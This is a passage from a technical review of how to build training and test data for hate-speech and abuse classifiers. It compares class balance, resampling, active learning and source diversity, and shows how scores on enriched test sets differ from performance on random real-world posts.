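It is reasonable to assume that more positives mainly help a fine-tuned model recognise the variety of harmful posts, while more negatives mainly reduce its false alarms. Negatives that resemble positives should be the most useful. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (Mussmann, Jia and Liang, 2020) studied two tasks, finding questions that mean the same thing and finding sentences that answer a question, where as many as 99.99% of candidate pairs can be negatives. Leading models trained on existing datasets, which had been built to balance the classes, had an average precision of only 2.4% when positives were realistically rare. The researchers then used active learning with a BERT-based model to build new training sets, which were also balanced but contained more informative negatives. Average precision rose to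 32.5% on one task and 20.1% on the other. Because the method chose new training pairs, the negatives may not explain all of the improvement, but it clearly did not require training data with the natural ratio of positives to negatives.

Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. If a developer can keep only about as many negatives as positives, the best negatives to keep are mostly those that a preliminary model scores as likely to be positive. On a dataset of more than 300 billion ad views, this usually beat keeping negatives at random, and it worked best when the sample also included some easy negatives.

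### The best mix for a fixed number of labels

If a budget covers a fixed number of training examples, each extra positive means one fewer negative. Weiss and Provost (2003), in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, tested this trade-off with decision trees on 26 datasets. For each dataset, they kept the training-set size constant and tried 13 mixes, from 2% to 95% positives, including the natural one. They corrected the trees' probability estimates for the altered mix, because a tree trained on a high share of positives would otherwise flag too many examples.

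The best mix of positives and negatives depended on the measure. By error rate, the natural mix was the best, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, on 17 of the 26 datasets. An even mix was never in this top group on the 12 datasets with the rarest positives. By AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive above a random negative, an even mix was in the top group on 19 datasets and the natural mix on 14.

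The measures can give very different results, as they do on the dataset with the rarest positives, where the task is to recognise the letter A. Positives make up 3.9% of that dataset, and each training set had about 585 examples.

| Positives in training | Approximate number | AUC | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% (natural) | 23 | 0.772 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 468 | 0.954 | 12.4% |

With 468 positives, the tree ranked letters much better, but it had only about 117 negatives (letters other than A) to learn from, and its error rate was more than four times as high. This fits Juba and Le's argument about false alarms. AUC barely reflects the problem because, like the true and false positive rates, it does not depend on how common positives are in the test set. A moderation team would do better to compare training mixes by average precision at a realistic prevalence.

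A good mix of positives and negatives can help as much as labelling more examples. On a set of census records, Weiss and Provost found that a small training set with 80% positives produced a higher AUC than one twice the size with 40% or fewer. The mix mattered less as training sets grew.

These experiments assume that the developer can choose an example's class before paying for it. A bank can do this if it stores confirmed frauds separately, but a moderation team learns the class only from the label. Unless the team can find likely positives beforehand, it can afford only the natural mix of positives and negatives.

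### Resampling and reweighting

A team that already has its labels can still change how training uses them. Undersampling discards negatives, and oversampling repeats positives. SMOTE creates artificial positives from the features of similar real ones. Reweighting makes mistakes on positives count for more in the cross-entropy loss. These methods will probably help little, because none of them adds a real positive.

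Rebalancing the training data, for example by oversampling positives, largely moves the decision threshold. Williams points out that the log-odds are the sum of one part that depends on the post and another that depends only on the balance of classes in training. Changing the balance therefore raises or lowers every score by the same amount, without changing the ranking. This is exact only for a model that has learned the classes correctly, but it suggests that a developer could often get the same effect by lowering the threshold. Oversampling can also do harm. In Wang's analysis, repeating positives a random number of times raises the variance of the estimates by up to 25%, with the worst case when each positive gets one extra copy on average.

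Juba and Le used four datasets and four kinds of classifier to compare resampling with collecting more data. They applied eight resampling methods to 10% of each dataset, then trained the same classifiers on 80% without resampling. The results below are for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples, on satellite images with about 10% positives.

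| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 643 examples | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 643, undersampled | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 643, oversampled | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| 643, best SMOTE variant | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 5,149 examples | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Resampling raised recall but lowered precision, while more data improved both. The pattern was similar elsewhere. Resampling improved both measures in only seven of the 96 cases that didn't involve random forests, which combine many decision trees. It helped random forests more often, and on one dataset a SMOTE variant gave them higher recall than the much larger training set did, with the same precision. The comparison is also a little unfair to resampling, which requires no new labels, whereas the larger training sets needed at least eight times as many labels.

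*A Study of the Class Imbalance Problem in Abusive Language Detection* (Zhang, Hangya and Fraser, 2024) is the most direct test for abusive language. It compared ten remedies for class imbalance on BERT classifiers across eight English datasets, training each version three times. The average macro F1 was 74.0% without any remedy. Random oversampling raised it the most, to 74.6%, and undersampling raised it to 74.2%. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets right with confidence, raised it to 74.5%. Oversampling and focal loss each helped on seven of the eight datasets, so the benefit is probably real, but on several datasets it is smaller than the typical variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner.

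Fully balancing the classes was usually a mistake. Too much oversampling made BERT overfit to repeated posts, and too much undersampling threw away useful negatives. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting by halving the imbalance, for instance from 12 negatives per positive to six.

They also varied the data itself, using comments from news sites:

| Comments | Toxic share | Toxic comments | Macro F1 |
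|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8% | 400 | 76.0% |
| 5,000 | 12% | 590 | 79.0% |
| 20,000 | 8% | 1,600 | 79.2% |
| 40,000 | 8% | 3,200 | 79.2% |

The three-point gain from 190 extra positives, nearly as large as the gain from 15,000 extra comments, probably overstates their value. The researchers appear to have drawn the test comments from the same resampled set, which would have made the test easier. By the precision formula, a classifier with unchanged true and false positive rates would gain about two of the three points just from the higher share of toxic comments in the test set. Positives also have diminishing returns. In the last row, going from 1,600 toxic comments to 3,200, with the negatives doubled as well, raised the score by 0.03 points.

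## Choosing which examples to label

A team can use keywords or an earlier classifier's scores to guess which posts are harmful before anyone reads them, and label only the posts that look most useful. The learning curve depends on how posts are selected as well as on the model. The same model on the same traffic may improve faster with selected posts than with random ones, or level off at a different score, so a curve measured on randomly chosen posts can't predict the gain from selected ones.

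### The active-learning loop

In active learning, the current model chooses which unlabelled items people label next. Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The team gathers a large pool of unlabelled posts and labels a small starting set, called the seed.
2. It fine-tunes a classifier on the labels it has.
3. The classifier scores the posts in the pool.
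4. A selection rule uses the scores to pick a batch, perhaps 50 posts.
5. People label the batch, and the team adds it to the training set.
6. The team repeats steps 2 to 5 until the classifier is good enough or the money runs out.

Uncertainty sampling picks the posts that score closest to 0.5, near the decision boundary, while certainty sampling picks the posts with the highest scores. If five posts score 0.97, 0.90, 0.52, 0.45 and 0.02 and the team can label only two, uncertainty sampling picks the posts at 0.52 and 0.45, and certainty sampling picks those at 0.97 and 0.90. Diversity methods pick posts that differ from one another, for example one from each cluster of similar posts.

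Certainty sampling targets positives, but uncertainty sampling also finds many. If the scores are accurate probabilities, about half of the posts that score 0.5 are positive, however rare positives are in the pool. *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022) similarly explains that active learning tends to produce balanced training sets because the classes are more evenly mixed near the decision boundary than elsewhere. Neural networks' scores are often poor estimates of probability, so the real share may be well below half.

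Uncertainty sampling can also miss whole kinds of abuse. Suppose the seed's only positives are insults against one religious group. The classifier scores similar insults near 0.5 and everything else, including slurs against other groups, near 0. Each new batch then refines the boundary around the same kind of abuse, and the team may spend its whole budget without finding another. *AnchorAL* (Lesci and Vlachos, 2024) calls this path dependence. Its remedy is to take ten varied labelled examples from each class, find the 50 items in the pool most similar to each, and choose only among those. On product data with 0.09% positives, this gave a 20% larger area under the learning curve than letting the model choose among 10,000 random items each round, with the same number of labels.

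### Keywords and pooling

Keyword sampling, the usual way to build a hate speech dataset, needs no classifier and finds plenty of positives, but it misses any abuse that doesn't contain the chosen words. It can also produce a very narrow sample. Rahman and colleagues point to a well-known dataset of tweets in which one user wrote 96% of the racist tweets and another wrote 44% of the sexist ones.

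Rahman and colleagues built a dataset by pooling, a method from research on search engines. They trained five kinds of classifier on five existing hate speech datasets and used them to score a large random sample of tweets. They pooled every tweet that at least one classifier scored above a threshold, then labelled a random selection from the pool. Labelling only the top-ranked tweets had yielded a less varied set of hateful tweets.

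For every 100 hateful tweets that contained a known hate word, the resulting dataset had 14.6 that did not. An earlier dataset that combined keywords with random sampling had 10.4, and datasets built only from keywords have none by definition. The improvement is modest, perhaps because most of the classifiers had been trained on keyword-based data.

The team then simulated active learning on the 4,725 pooled tweets, hiding each tweet's label until the model selected it. Certainty sampling did better than uncertainty sampling, especially in the first fifth of the labelling. Once half of the tweets were labelled, active learning had found about 80% of the hateful ones, whereas random sampling would find 50%. Rahman and colleagues also report an F1 of at least 0.9 at that point, but they counted the human labels for that half as correct predictions, so the classifier's F1 on new tweets would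 be lower.

### Active learning at three levels of rarity

Kirk and colleagues tested how the benefit of active learning depends on how much of the data is abusive. They used Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks and tweets labelled as abusive or hateful. From each source they made three pools of 20,000 items, containing 50%, 10% and 5% abuse, and test sets with the same proportions. Each 5% pool held 1,000 abusive items.

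The simulation normally began with 20 labels and added 50 at a time, up to 2,000, retraining the classifier from scratch each round. The researchers compared two models, an 82-million-parameter transformer distilled from RoBERTa and an SVM that used word counts. They ran each model three times with uncertainty sampling and three times with random sampling. Two diversity methods reached high scores but needed more labels to do so.

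The table shows the transformer's macro F1 and the number of selected labels that each model needed to reach 90% of the transformer's full-pool score.

| Pool | All 20,000 labels | Best with up to 2,000 selected | Labels for 90%, transformer | Labels for 90%, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 50% abuse | 0.920 | 0.920 | 170 | 1,570 |
| Wikipedia, 10% | 0.859 | 0.866 | 170 | 320 |
| Wikipedia, 5% | 0.807 | 0.855 | 220 | 170 |
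| Tweets, 50% | 0.939 | 0.938 | 170 | 220 |
| Tweets, 10% | 0.904 | 0.902 | 220 | 170 |
| Tweets, 5% | 0.844 | 0.856 | 300 | 170 |

The transformer needed only 170 to 300 labels, or about 1% of the pool. The run that needed 300 began with 200 labels instead of 20. But 90% of the full-pool macro F1 is an easier target than it sounds. For the 5% Wikipedia pool, the target is 0.73 and a classifier that never flags anything scores 0.49, so reaching the target takes only about three-quarters of the full pool's improvement. The SVM reached the target with fewer labels than the transformer in three of the six pools, although its best score was always lower.

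Random sampling achieved most of the saving compared with labelling the full pool. In the 10% and 5% Wikipedia pools, the transformer needed only 100 to 150 more labels with random sampling than with uncertainty sampling. At 60 cents a label, uncertainty sampling would save $60 to $90, which could easily be less than the cost of setting up active learning. It also raised the score by 2 to 4 points over random sampling in these pools, and its advantage was generally larger when abuse was rarer.

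Kirk and colleagues attribute that advantage to balance. Random training sets had the same share of abuse as the pool, while the selected sets moved towards half abusive and half harmless. The selected sets don't seem to have caused overfitting to one source, because the advantage over random sampling was even larger when the researchers trained on Wikipedia and tested on tweets, or the reverse. But most of the abuse in both sources is explicit, which may make it easier to learn from a few examples.

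### Can more data be worse?

In the 5% Wikipedia pool, the transformer scored 0.855 when trained on at most 2,000 selected examples and 0.807 when trained on all 20,000. Kirk and colleagues conclude that more data can make a classifier worse.

The full pool includes every comment that active learning selected, so its labels can't contain less information. The result therefore suggests only that the training procedure used the pool's 19,000 harmless comments badly. A developer who already had all 20,000 labels could discard some of the harmless comments or lower the decision threshold. Kirk and colleagues don't report results for either change, so we don't know how much of the 4.8-point gap would remain.

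The other pools suggest that imbalance was part of the problem. With 50% abuse, the selected labels and the full pool gave practically the same score, and with 10% they differed by less than a point. With 5%, selection scored higher on both sources, but by only 1.2 points on tweets. But imbalance may not explain all of the Wikipedia gap, since the best remedy for imbalance in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues raised macro F1 by only 0.6 points on average.

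The scoring also favoured active learning. The 0.855 is the highest test score from a run of about 40 rounds, whereas the full-pool classifier's score wasn't picked from a series. Scores fluctuate from round to round, so the highest of 40 will usually be somewhat too high. If the 2-to-4-point advantage over random sampling also refers to highest scores, then classifiers trained on up to 2,000 random comments scored about 0.82 to 0.84, a lead over the full pool that clever selection can't explain.

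More data helped the SVM in the balanced Wikipedia pool. It scored 0.836 with up to 2,000 selected labels and 0.875 with all 20,000.

### A steeper curve or a higher plateau?

In a fixed pool, selection can't change the classifier's score once everything is labelled, provided that the team trains the final classifier in the same way. In the balanced pools, selection let the transformer reach roughly its full-pool score with a tenth of the labels, and further labels didn't raise the score.

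A platform has a practically unlimited pool of posts, so the team runs out of money long before it runs out of posts to label. If selection makes positives 18 times as common among the labelled posts, and only positives matter, 1,000 selected labels help as much as 18,000 random ones. The team can then reach a higher score on the same budget, even if the theoretical plateau does not rise. But selection could lower the plateau in practice if it never finds some kinds of abuse.

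Choosing which examples to label helps much less when the pool is already rich in positives. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared four active-learning methods with random sampling for detecting hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. A language model had first removed comments that weren't about immigration, which cut the collection from 277,902 to 25,974. About 22% of the comments in the human-labelled test set were hostile. The comparison used up to 530 labels, four pre-trained models and ten runs of each.

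With human labels, uncertainty sampling finished 0.2 to 2.6 points of macro F1 ahead of random sampling. With labels from GPT-5.2, it ranged from 1.9 points ahead to 2.6 points behind. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that no method was reliably better than random, but they warn that this may not hold for unfiltered pools. In their study, a filter had already raised the share of relevant comments in the pool.

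Machine labels may also make selection unnecessary, because they can be cheap enough for a team to label its entire pool. GPT-5.2 labelled the whole filtered pool for $28, while 3,800 human labels cost $316. Classifiers trained on 24,774 of the machine labels scored 2.4 to 4.5 points higher than those trained on the human labels with three of the four models, and 2.2 points lower with the fourth. Returns from machine labels also diminished, with the increase from 3,800 to 24,774 labels adding between 1 and 3 points with three models and lowering the score of the fourth. Teams still need human labels for testing.

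### Searching real traffic

Active learning is most useful when positives are very rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build a moderation model. The company combined random posts, posts that scored above a threshold for some category of harm, and posts that scored close to 0.5. The random posts kept some of the training data representative of real traffic.

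To measure the benefit, the team started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds on text that customers sent through OpenAI's service. In each round, the current model scored 500,000 samples, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. The team repeated the procedure with random sampling. The table shows how many labelled samples contained each kind of content.

| Content | Random sampling | Active learning |
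|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Violent | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Hateful | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Hateful, with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Any undesired category | 3.4% | 40% |

At 60 cents a label, finding one hateful example would cost about $350 with random sampling and $19 with active learning, excluding computing costs. Active learning also improved average precision more in every category. But even at 0.67%, 6,000 labelled examples would include only about 40 hateful threats, so a team could still mistake a shortage of positives for a plateau.

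In *Multilingual Detection of Personal Employment Status on Twitter*, Tonneau, Adjodah and colleagues (2022) looked for even rarer positives. These were tweets in which people disclosed that they had lost a job, found one or were searching for one, about one tweet in 10,000. The team began with thousands of tweets that contained chosen keywords, then added 100 per category in each round. Annotators labelled each new batch as the model selected it, so the process was not simulated.

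For English tweets by unemployed people, average precision on random tweets rose from 0.14 to 0.83 after one round. Performance levelled off after about five rounds on average, well above what the same number of keyword-selected labels achieved. This is better evidence than the simulations that changing the selection method can improve a classifier that seems to have plateaued. The keyword-trained classifier ranked many irrelevant tweets at the top, and labelling some of those probably taught it to distinguish them from relevant ones. Uncertainty sampling, certainty sampling and a method that also searched for new phrases all worked, and none was consistently best. The gains could be smaller for content moderation, because hate speech may be less formulaic than announcements about jobs.

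A team can also search for items that resemble known positives. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, did this at Google for ads that are offensive only when paired with a particular search query, such as a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone looking for a dress for an eight-year-old. They built a network that linked ads with similar images and landing pages, and spread the label "offensive" from human-labelled ads to neighbouring ones. Ads that scored above a threshold were then starting points for finding borderline pairs of queries and ads.

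People labelled several thousand of these mined pairs to train a large model, which then labelled millions more to train a small, fast one. The small model more than doubled the baseline's area under the precision-recall curve, a measure close to average precision. In a live test, it cut the number of offensive pairs shown by over 80% at the same false positive rate. Kumar and colleagues changed the model and the source of labels at the same time, so we can't tell how much the mining contributed. Searching by similarity also can't easily find offensive ads that are unlike the known ones.

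### What simulations leave out

Researchers usually simulate active learning on already labelled datasets, which guarantees plenty of positives in the pool. Even in Kirk and colleagues' pools, where 5% of examples were positive, the share of hate was about 30 times that in the random Nigerian sample.

A project may struggle to start if its seed examples don't include both classes. When Kirk and colleagues chose 20 seeds at random, this caused a third of the runs on the 10% Wikipedia pool and all of the runs on the 5% pool to fail. At a prevalence of 0.16%, 20 random posts have a 97% chance of containing no positives. Kirk and colleagues solved this by using a list of 652 keywords to choose seeds, but their keyword rule missed 72% of the personal attacks on Wikipedia. Seeds chosen this way start the classifier on explicit abuse, which makes path dependence more likely. For categories with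 almost no examples, OpenAI used GPT-3 to write artificial ones and then labelled them.

Retraining and rescoring also take time, and annotators may have to wait. In a test with toxic comments, Lesci and Vlachos allowed each method six hours. Standard active learning, which rescored the whole pool before every batch of 25, collected 2,900 labels, while their method collected 4,200. Judging by the published areas under the curves, both methods had about the same average F1 over the completed rounds, so the main benefit on this task was speed. Larger batches mean fewer interruptions, but in experiments by Kirk and colleagues they increased the number of labels needed by at least 150.

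Simulations normally assign every label the same cost. Margatina and Aletras point out that examples that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too, so the selected examples may take longer to label. They also note that a real team runs the process only once and can't get its money back if the selection goes badly. An average over several simulated runs is a poor measure of that risk.

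The selected data may suit only the model that selected it. Margatina and Aletras cite experiments in which a different kind of model learned more from a random sample than from an actively selected one. This matters because teams often keep using labels after they replace the model. The team also can't use the selected examples to estimate how common abuse is or how precise the classifier will be on real traffic, so it needs a separate random sample.

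Margatina and Aletras suspect that simulations underestimate active learning, because curated datasets are so uniform that any subset is about as good as another. They acknowledge that convenient seeds and stable data could instead make simulations overestimate it. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who work on language technology and found the same obstacles as a survey over 15 years earlier: complicated set-up, uncertain savings and inadequate tools.

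Uncertainty sampling may expose annotators to more abuse even when it needs fewer labels. In the Wikipedia pool with 5% abuse, the transformer needed 320 to 370 labels to reach the 90% target with random sampling, and only 16 to 19 of those comments would be abusive. It needed 220 with uncertainty sampling, but if a fifth of those were abusive, annotators would read 44 abusive comments. A team that wants to protect its annotators should count the abusive comments they read as well as the total labels.

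## Test-set gains that do not carry over to real traffic

Suppose the team with 1,000 labels buys another 1,000 and its macro F1 rises only from 0.730 to 0.735. The curve could be flat for any of three reasons:

- The classifier has learned the task about as well as it can.
- The new posts resemble the old ones so closely that the classifier has little left to learn from them.
- The classifier still makes many mistakes, but on kinds of posts that the test set barely contains.

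If the classifier has learned the task, the team can stop labelling. If the new posts are too similar to the old ones, the team should collect posts in a different way. If the test set lacks difficult posts, the team needs a better test set before it can choose between these options.

A single learning curve can't show whether gains will carry over to real traffic, because developers usually take the test set from the same collection as the training data. Rahman and colleagues point out that when a team collects tweets by searching for certain words, both sets lack the hate that the search misses. A classifier that recognises only those words could then get an excellent test score.

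### Enriched and random samples of Nigerian tweets

In their study of Nigerian Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far such scores can be from performance on real traffic. They trained classifiers on 4,012 labelled tweets, having found 1,607 with keywords and 2,405 by certainty sampling. Between a quarter and a third of the tweets were hateful. The team used three test sets:

- a holdout set, which was a random tenth of the labelled tweets
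- a top-scored set of 1,965 other tweets that the classifiers had ranked highly, half of them hateful
- the random sample of 30,000 tweets, with its 49 hateful ones.

The table shows average precision, in percent.

| Model | Holdout | Top-scored | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 83.6 | 88.5 | 34.0 |
| NaijaXLM-T | 83.4 | 89.3 | 33.7 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 82.3 | 85.3 | 29.7 |
| XLM-T | 79.0 | 84.5 | 22.5 |
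| HateBERT | 67.8 | 78.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | – | 60.3 | 3.1 |

The best classifiers scored between 83% and 90% on the two enriched test sets but only 34% on the random sample. The researchers made one of the models, NaijaXLM-T, by further pre-training an older multilingual model on 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets. The other models date from 2020 to 2023.

Most of this gap could come from false alarms that the enriched sets are too small to reveal. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless tweets makes about three mistakes on the roughly 290 harmless tweets in the holdout set, but 300 on the random sample.

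The hate in the random sample was also less familiar. About 94% of it contained none of the search keywords, compared with 7.5% in the keyword sample and 72.5% in the certainty sample. Rarity and unfamiliarity both affect average precision. A team could separate their effects by comparing recall and the false positive rate on each test set, because neither measure depends on prevalence.

Small differences between models on the holdout set were often large on the random sample. NaijaXLM-T was about 4 points ahead of XLM-T on the holdout set and 11 points ahead on the random sample. A gain of a point or two on the flat part of a learning curve may therefore mean a larger gain on real traffic. But the random sample has only 49 hateful tweets, so the published margins of error for the best models are more than 4 points either way, which is too wide to reliably rank models with similar scores.

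After fine-tuning on HateXplain, a dataset of American posts, XLM-T scored 84.2% on held-out data but only 0.6% on the random Nigerian sample. One reason was that a common Hausa greeting contains a word that is an antisemitic slur in the United States. A model fine-tuned on Nigerian tweets about Fulani herdsmen scored only 3.3%, partly because its training data covered hatred of only one group, so it missed other kinds, such as misogyny.

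The 3.1% for GPT-3.5 is now mainly of historical interest. It comes from a version released in June 2023, and the prompt did not define hate speech. The team asked the model about each tweet five times and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. This allowed only six possible scores, a disadvantage on a measure that depends on ranking. But GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, still achieved high recall only with very low precision when Tonneau and colleagues tested it on random tweets in their eight-language study. Stronger models have appeared since.

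### What the errors cost in review time

In the Nigerian study, no classifier had both precision and recall above 50% at any threshold, and NaijaXLM-T's best F1 was 0.395. Tonneau and colleagues therefore considered having people review the highest-scoring tweets. Reviewing the top 1% would find 60% of the hateful tweets, and the top 10% would contain 76%.

Nigerian users posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023, of which roughly 1,500 would have been hateful. The 1% that the classifier scores highest would be 9,200 tweets, about one in ten of them hateful. The next 9% would be another 82,800 tweets, only about one in 350 of them hateful. At 100 tweets an hour, reading the top 1% would take 92 hours a day and find 60% of the hateful tweets, while reading the top 10% would take 920 hours a day and find 76%. These figures are rough because the 60% comes from finding 29 of just 49 hateful tweets,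 so chance alone could put the true recall anywhere from about 45% to 75%.

### Random tweets from other countries

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with 240,000 random tweets from a single day, 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. It tested existing classifiers instead of training new ones. Average precision was 87.2% on the hand-written HateCheck cases, 40% on academic datasets, and 9.4% on the random tweets.

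These percentages are not directly comparable because a random ordering scores roughly the share of positives, which is about 70% on HateCheck but averaged 0.7% in the random samples. The later eight-language study found 0.29% for the same day, probably because it followed Twitter's own policy, whereas *HateDay* also counted attacks on political groups. Relative to chance, the classifiers did better on the random tweets than on HateCheck, but they were still far too inaccurate to remove posts automatically.

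The drop varied by language. Scores for the toxicity rater Perspective fell from 58.9% on academic data to 10.1% on random tweets in English, but only from 40.1% to 37.7% in French. A team therefore can't estimate performance on real traffic by subtracting a standard amount from a test score.

Insults that don't target a protected group were a major source of false alarms. On average, they made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. They were also more common than hate speech, from 2.5 times as common in French to 19 times in Portuguese. A test set in which hate speech is as common as these insults would hide much of this problem.

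Across the 12 samples Tonneau and colleagues studied, performance was higher where academic datasets covered the groups that people attacked (correlation 0.76). For instance, Indian datasets covered religious hatred, which was common in the Indian sample, but English datasets contained little of the political hate that was common in the English tweets. The number of academic labels available did not correlate significantly with performance (the estimate was −0.47).

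This supports looking for new kinds of posts, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the correlations. There are only 12 samples, and some share datasets. Perspective was the best model on ten of the 12, and its training data are not public, so the number of academic labels may have had little effect on what it learned.

### When more labels help one test and hurt another

The experiment by Röttger and colleagues shows how much a learning curve can depend on the test set. Besides the held-out tweets, they scored every classifier on Multilingual HateCheck, which has around 3,000 cases in each language, none of them in the training data. The cases cover different kinds of hate against seven groups, along with harmless statements that classifiers often get wrong, such as posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. Since about 70% of the cases are hateful, a classifier that never flags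 anything has a macro F1 of 0.23.

The table shows the macro F1 of the multilingual model that the team first fine-tuned on the adversarial English posts.

| Language | Held-out, 10 labels | Held-out, 2,000 | HateCheck, 10 labels | HateCheck, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Portuguese | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Italian | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
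| Arabic | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

More labels raised the held-out score in every language but didn't raise the HateCheck score in any of them. In Hindi and Arabic, the HateCheck score fell by about half, and by 2,000 labels the models were flagging very little. A team that looked only at the held-out scores would have concluded that more labels were steadily improving its classifier.

Röttger and colleagues blame the narrow range of topics in the two datasets. The Hindi tweets came from trending hashtags about Covid and Indian politics, and the Arabic ones from keywords about hatred between Islamic sects. The models may have learned to detect hate only on those subjects.

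The decision threshold may also explain part of the loss. Hindi and Arabic have the lowest shares of hateful tweets of the five datasets, 12% and 22%, and training on mostly harmless tweets lowers the hate scores a classifier assigns overall. On a test where 70% of cases are hateful, the model would then miss many of them even if it still ranked the cases well. Average precision on HateCheck would show whether the ranking got worse, but the team reported only macro F1. If the ranking is still good, lowering the threshold would recover much of the loss.

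Röttger and colleagues report that, for models without English fine-tuning, HateCheck scores stopped improving after about 500 labels. This fits their Portuguese results, where the monolingual model scored 0.58 with 500 labels and 0.59 with 2,000. But their Spanish averages rose from 0.52 to 0.64 over the same range, while the monolingual Spanish model's score on held-out tweets rose only from 0.80 to 0.84. The later Spanish labels seem to have improved the model in ways that the held-out score mostly didn't measure, although HateCheck scores also varied more between random seeds.

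HateCheck is better at revealing weaknesses than at predicting performance on real traffic. A classifier that fails on simple statements of hate against some group will probably also miss such statements online. But 3,000 cases written as tests can't show how often the classifier will raise false alarms among millions of ordinary posts.

### Spreading the same number of labels more widely

If a narrow source is the problem, a more varied training set of the same size should do better. Tonneau and colleagues tested this in Nigeria by reducing their keyword and certainty samples to the same size and mix of classes. On the random tweets, classifiers trained on the certainty sample had significantly higher average precision. The gain was especially large for BERTweet and DeBERTaV3, which had no pre-training aimed at African languages.

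The researchers attribute the gain to diversity, and the certainty sample did contain more varied hate. But its harmless tweets also differed. They were mostly the current model's false alarms, and training on them should reduce the errors that lower precision on random traffic. Equalising the size and class mix doesn't separate this effect from that of more varied hate.

In *DoDo Learning*, Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2024) varied the source more directly. They collected tweets addressed to four groups of British public figures: male footballers, female footballers, male members of parliament (MPs) and female MPs. Annotators labelled each tweet as positive, neutral, critical or abusive. Each group had 3,000 training tweets, chosen to include plenty of abuse, and 3,000 randomly sampled test tweets, of which between 1% and 13% were abusive.

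The team fine-tuned DeBERTaV3 on different combinations of groups and tested it on all 12,000 test tweets. The abuse column below is calculated from the team's published error counts, which seem to come from a single run of each model.

| Training tweets | Groups | Macro F1, four classes | F1 on abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | one | 0.612–0.676 | 0.56–0.62 |
| 3,000 | four | 0.701 | 0.61 |
| 12,000 | four | 0.731 | 0.66 |

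Variety improved macro F1 more than quantity did. Training on 3,000 tweets spread over all four groups scored about 5 points higher than training on a single group did on average, and using four times as many tweets added only 3 more points. Williams and colleagues conclude that small amounts of diverse data are hugely beneficial.

Diversity helped less on abuse alone. Training on 3,000 tweets from all four groups gave an F1 on abuse of 0.61, about the same as training on 3,000 tweets about male MPs. Increasing the training set to 12,000 tweets added 4 points. Much of the benefit of variety in the headline score came from separating positive, neutral and critical tweets, which a moderation team may not need to do. Male MPs were also a good single source, since 84% of the abusive test tweets were aimed at MPs. A team that knew where most of its abuse occurred could do well by labelling data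 from there.

Some new sources helped much more than others. Adding 3,000 tweets about female footballers to the 3,000 about male footballers left the macro F1 almost unchanged, at 0.667 compared with 0.676 before. Adding tweets about either group of MPs instead raised it to about 0.72. Both additions were about new people, but only the tweets about MPs were on a new subject. Models trained on tweets about men did as well on tweets about women as on tweets about men, while models trained on tweets about footballers did much worse on tweets about MPs, and vice versa.

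Increasing variety also had diminishing returns. With 3,000 tweets in total, the best pairs of groups scored 0.708, slightly above the 0.701 for all four. The team used only three random seeds, so this doesn't prove that two groups are better, but it gives no reason to keep adding sources just for variety.

Williams and colleagues also took classifiers trained on one group and fine-tuned them further on between 50 and 3,000 tweets about another. In every case except the move from male footballers to male MPs, the score on the new group rose noticeably after 125 tweets and improved little after 500. The classifiers mostly kept their performance on the original group, unlike the Hindi and Arabic models on HateCheck.

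### When to change the source

Labelling posts from a new source is more worthwhile than labelling more from the old one when the new source covers posts that are common in real traffic but scarce in the training data. The benefit in *DoDo Learning* came mainly from adding a subject that made up half of the test set. If a platform carried only tweets about footballers, labels on tweets about MPs would probably not have been worth collecting. The study also can't show how a second 3,000 tweets about the same group would have compared, because no group had more than 3,000.

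Labels from other sources are also a poor substitute for labels from the traffic in question. Yuan and Rizoiu (2022), in *Detect Hate Speech in Unseen Domains using Multi-Task Learning*, trained BERT on eight datasets and tested it on a ninth, repeating this for each of the nine. The combined model beat every model trained on a single dataset in seven of the nine tests. On HatEval, a collection of tweets about immigrants and women, it had a macro F1 of 0.645 without HatEval labels. The score was 0.753 when the training data included HatEval.

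In one of the two tests it lost, the combined model did far worse than the best single-dataset model, scoring at most 0.405 compared with 0.605. Yuan and Rizoiu think this was because the ninth dataset had unusually specific labelling rules. They also found that adding other datasets to a model's own training data usually helped less after the fifth, and suggest that the later ones mostly repeated the earlier ones. Each extra dataset also added thousands of labels, so their results don't separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data.

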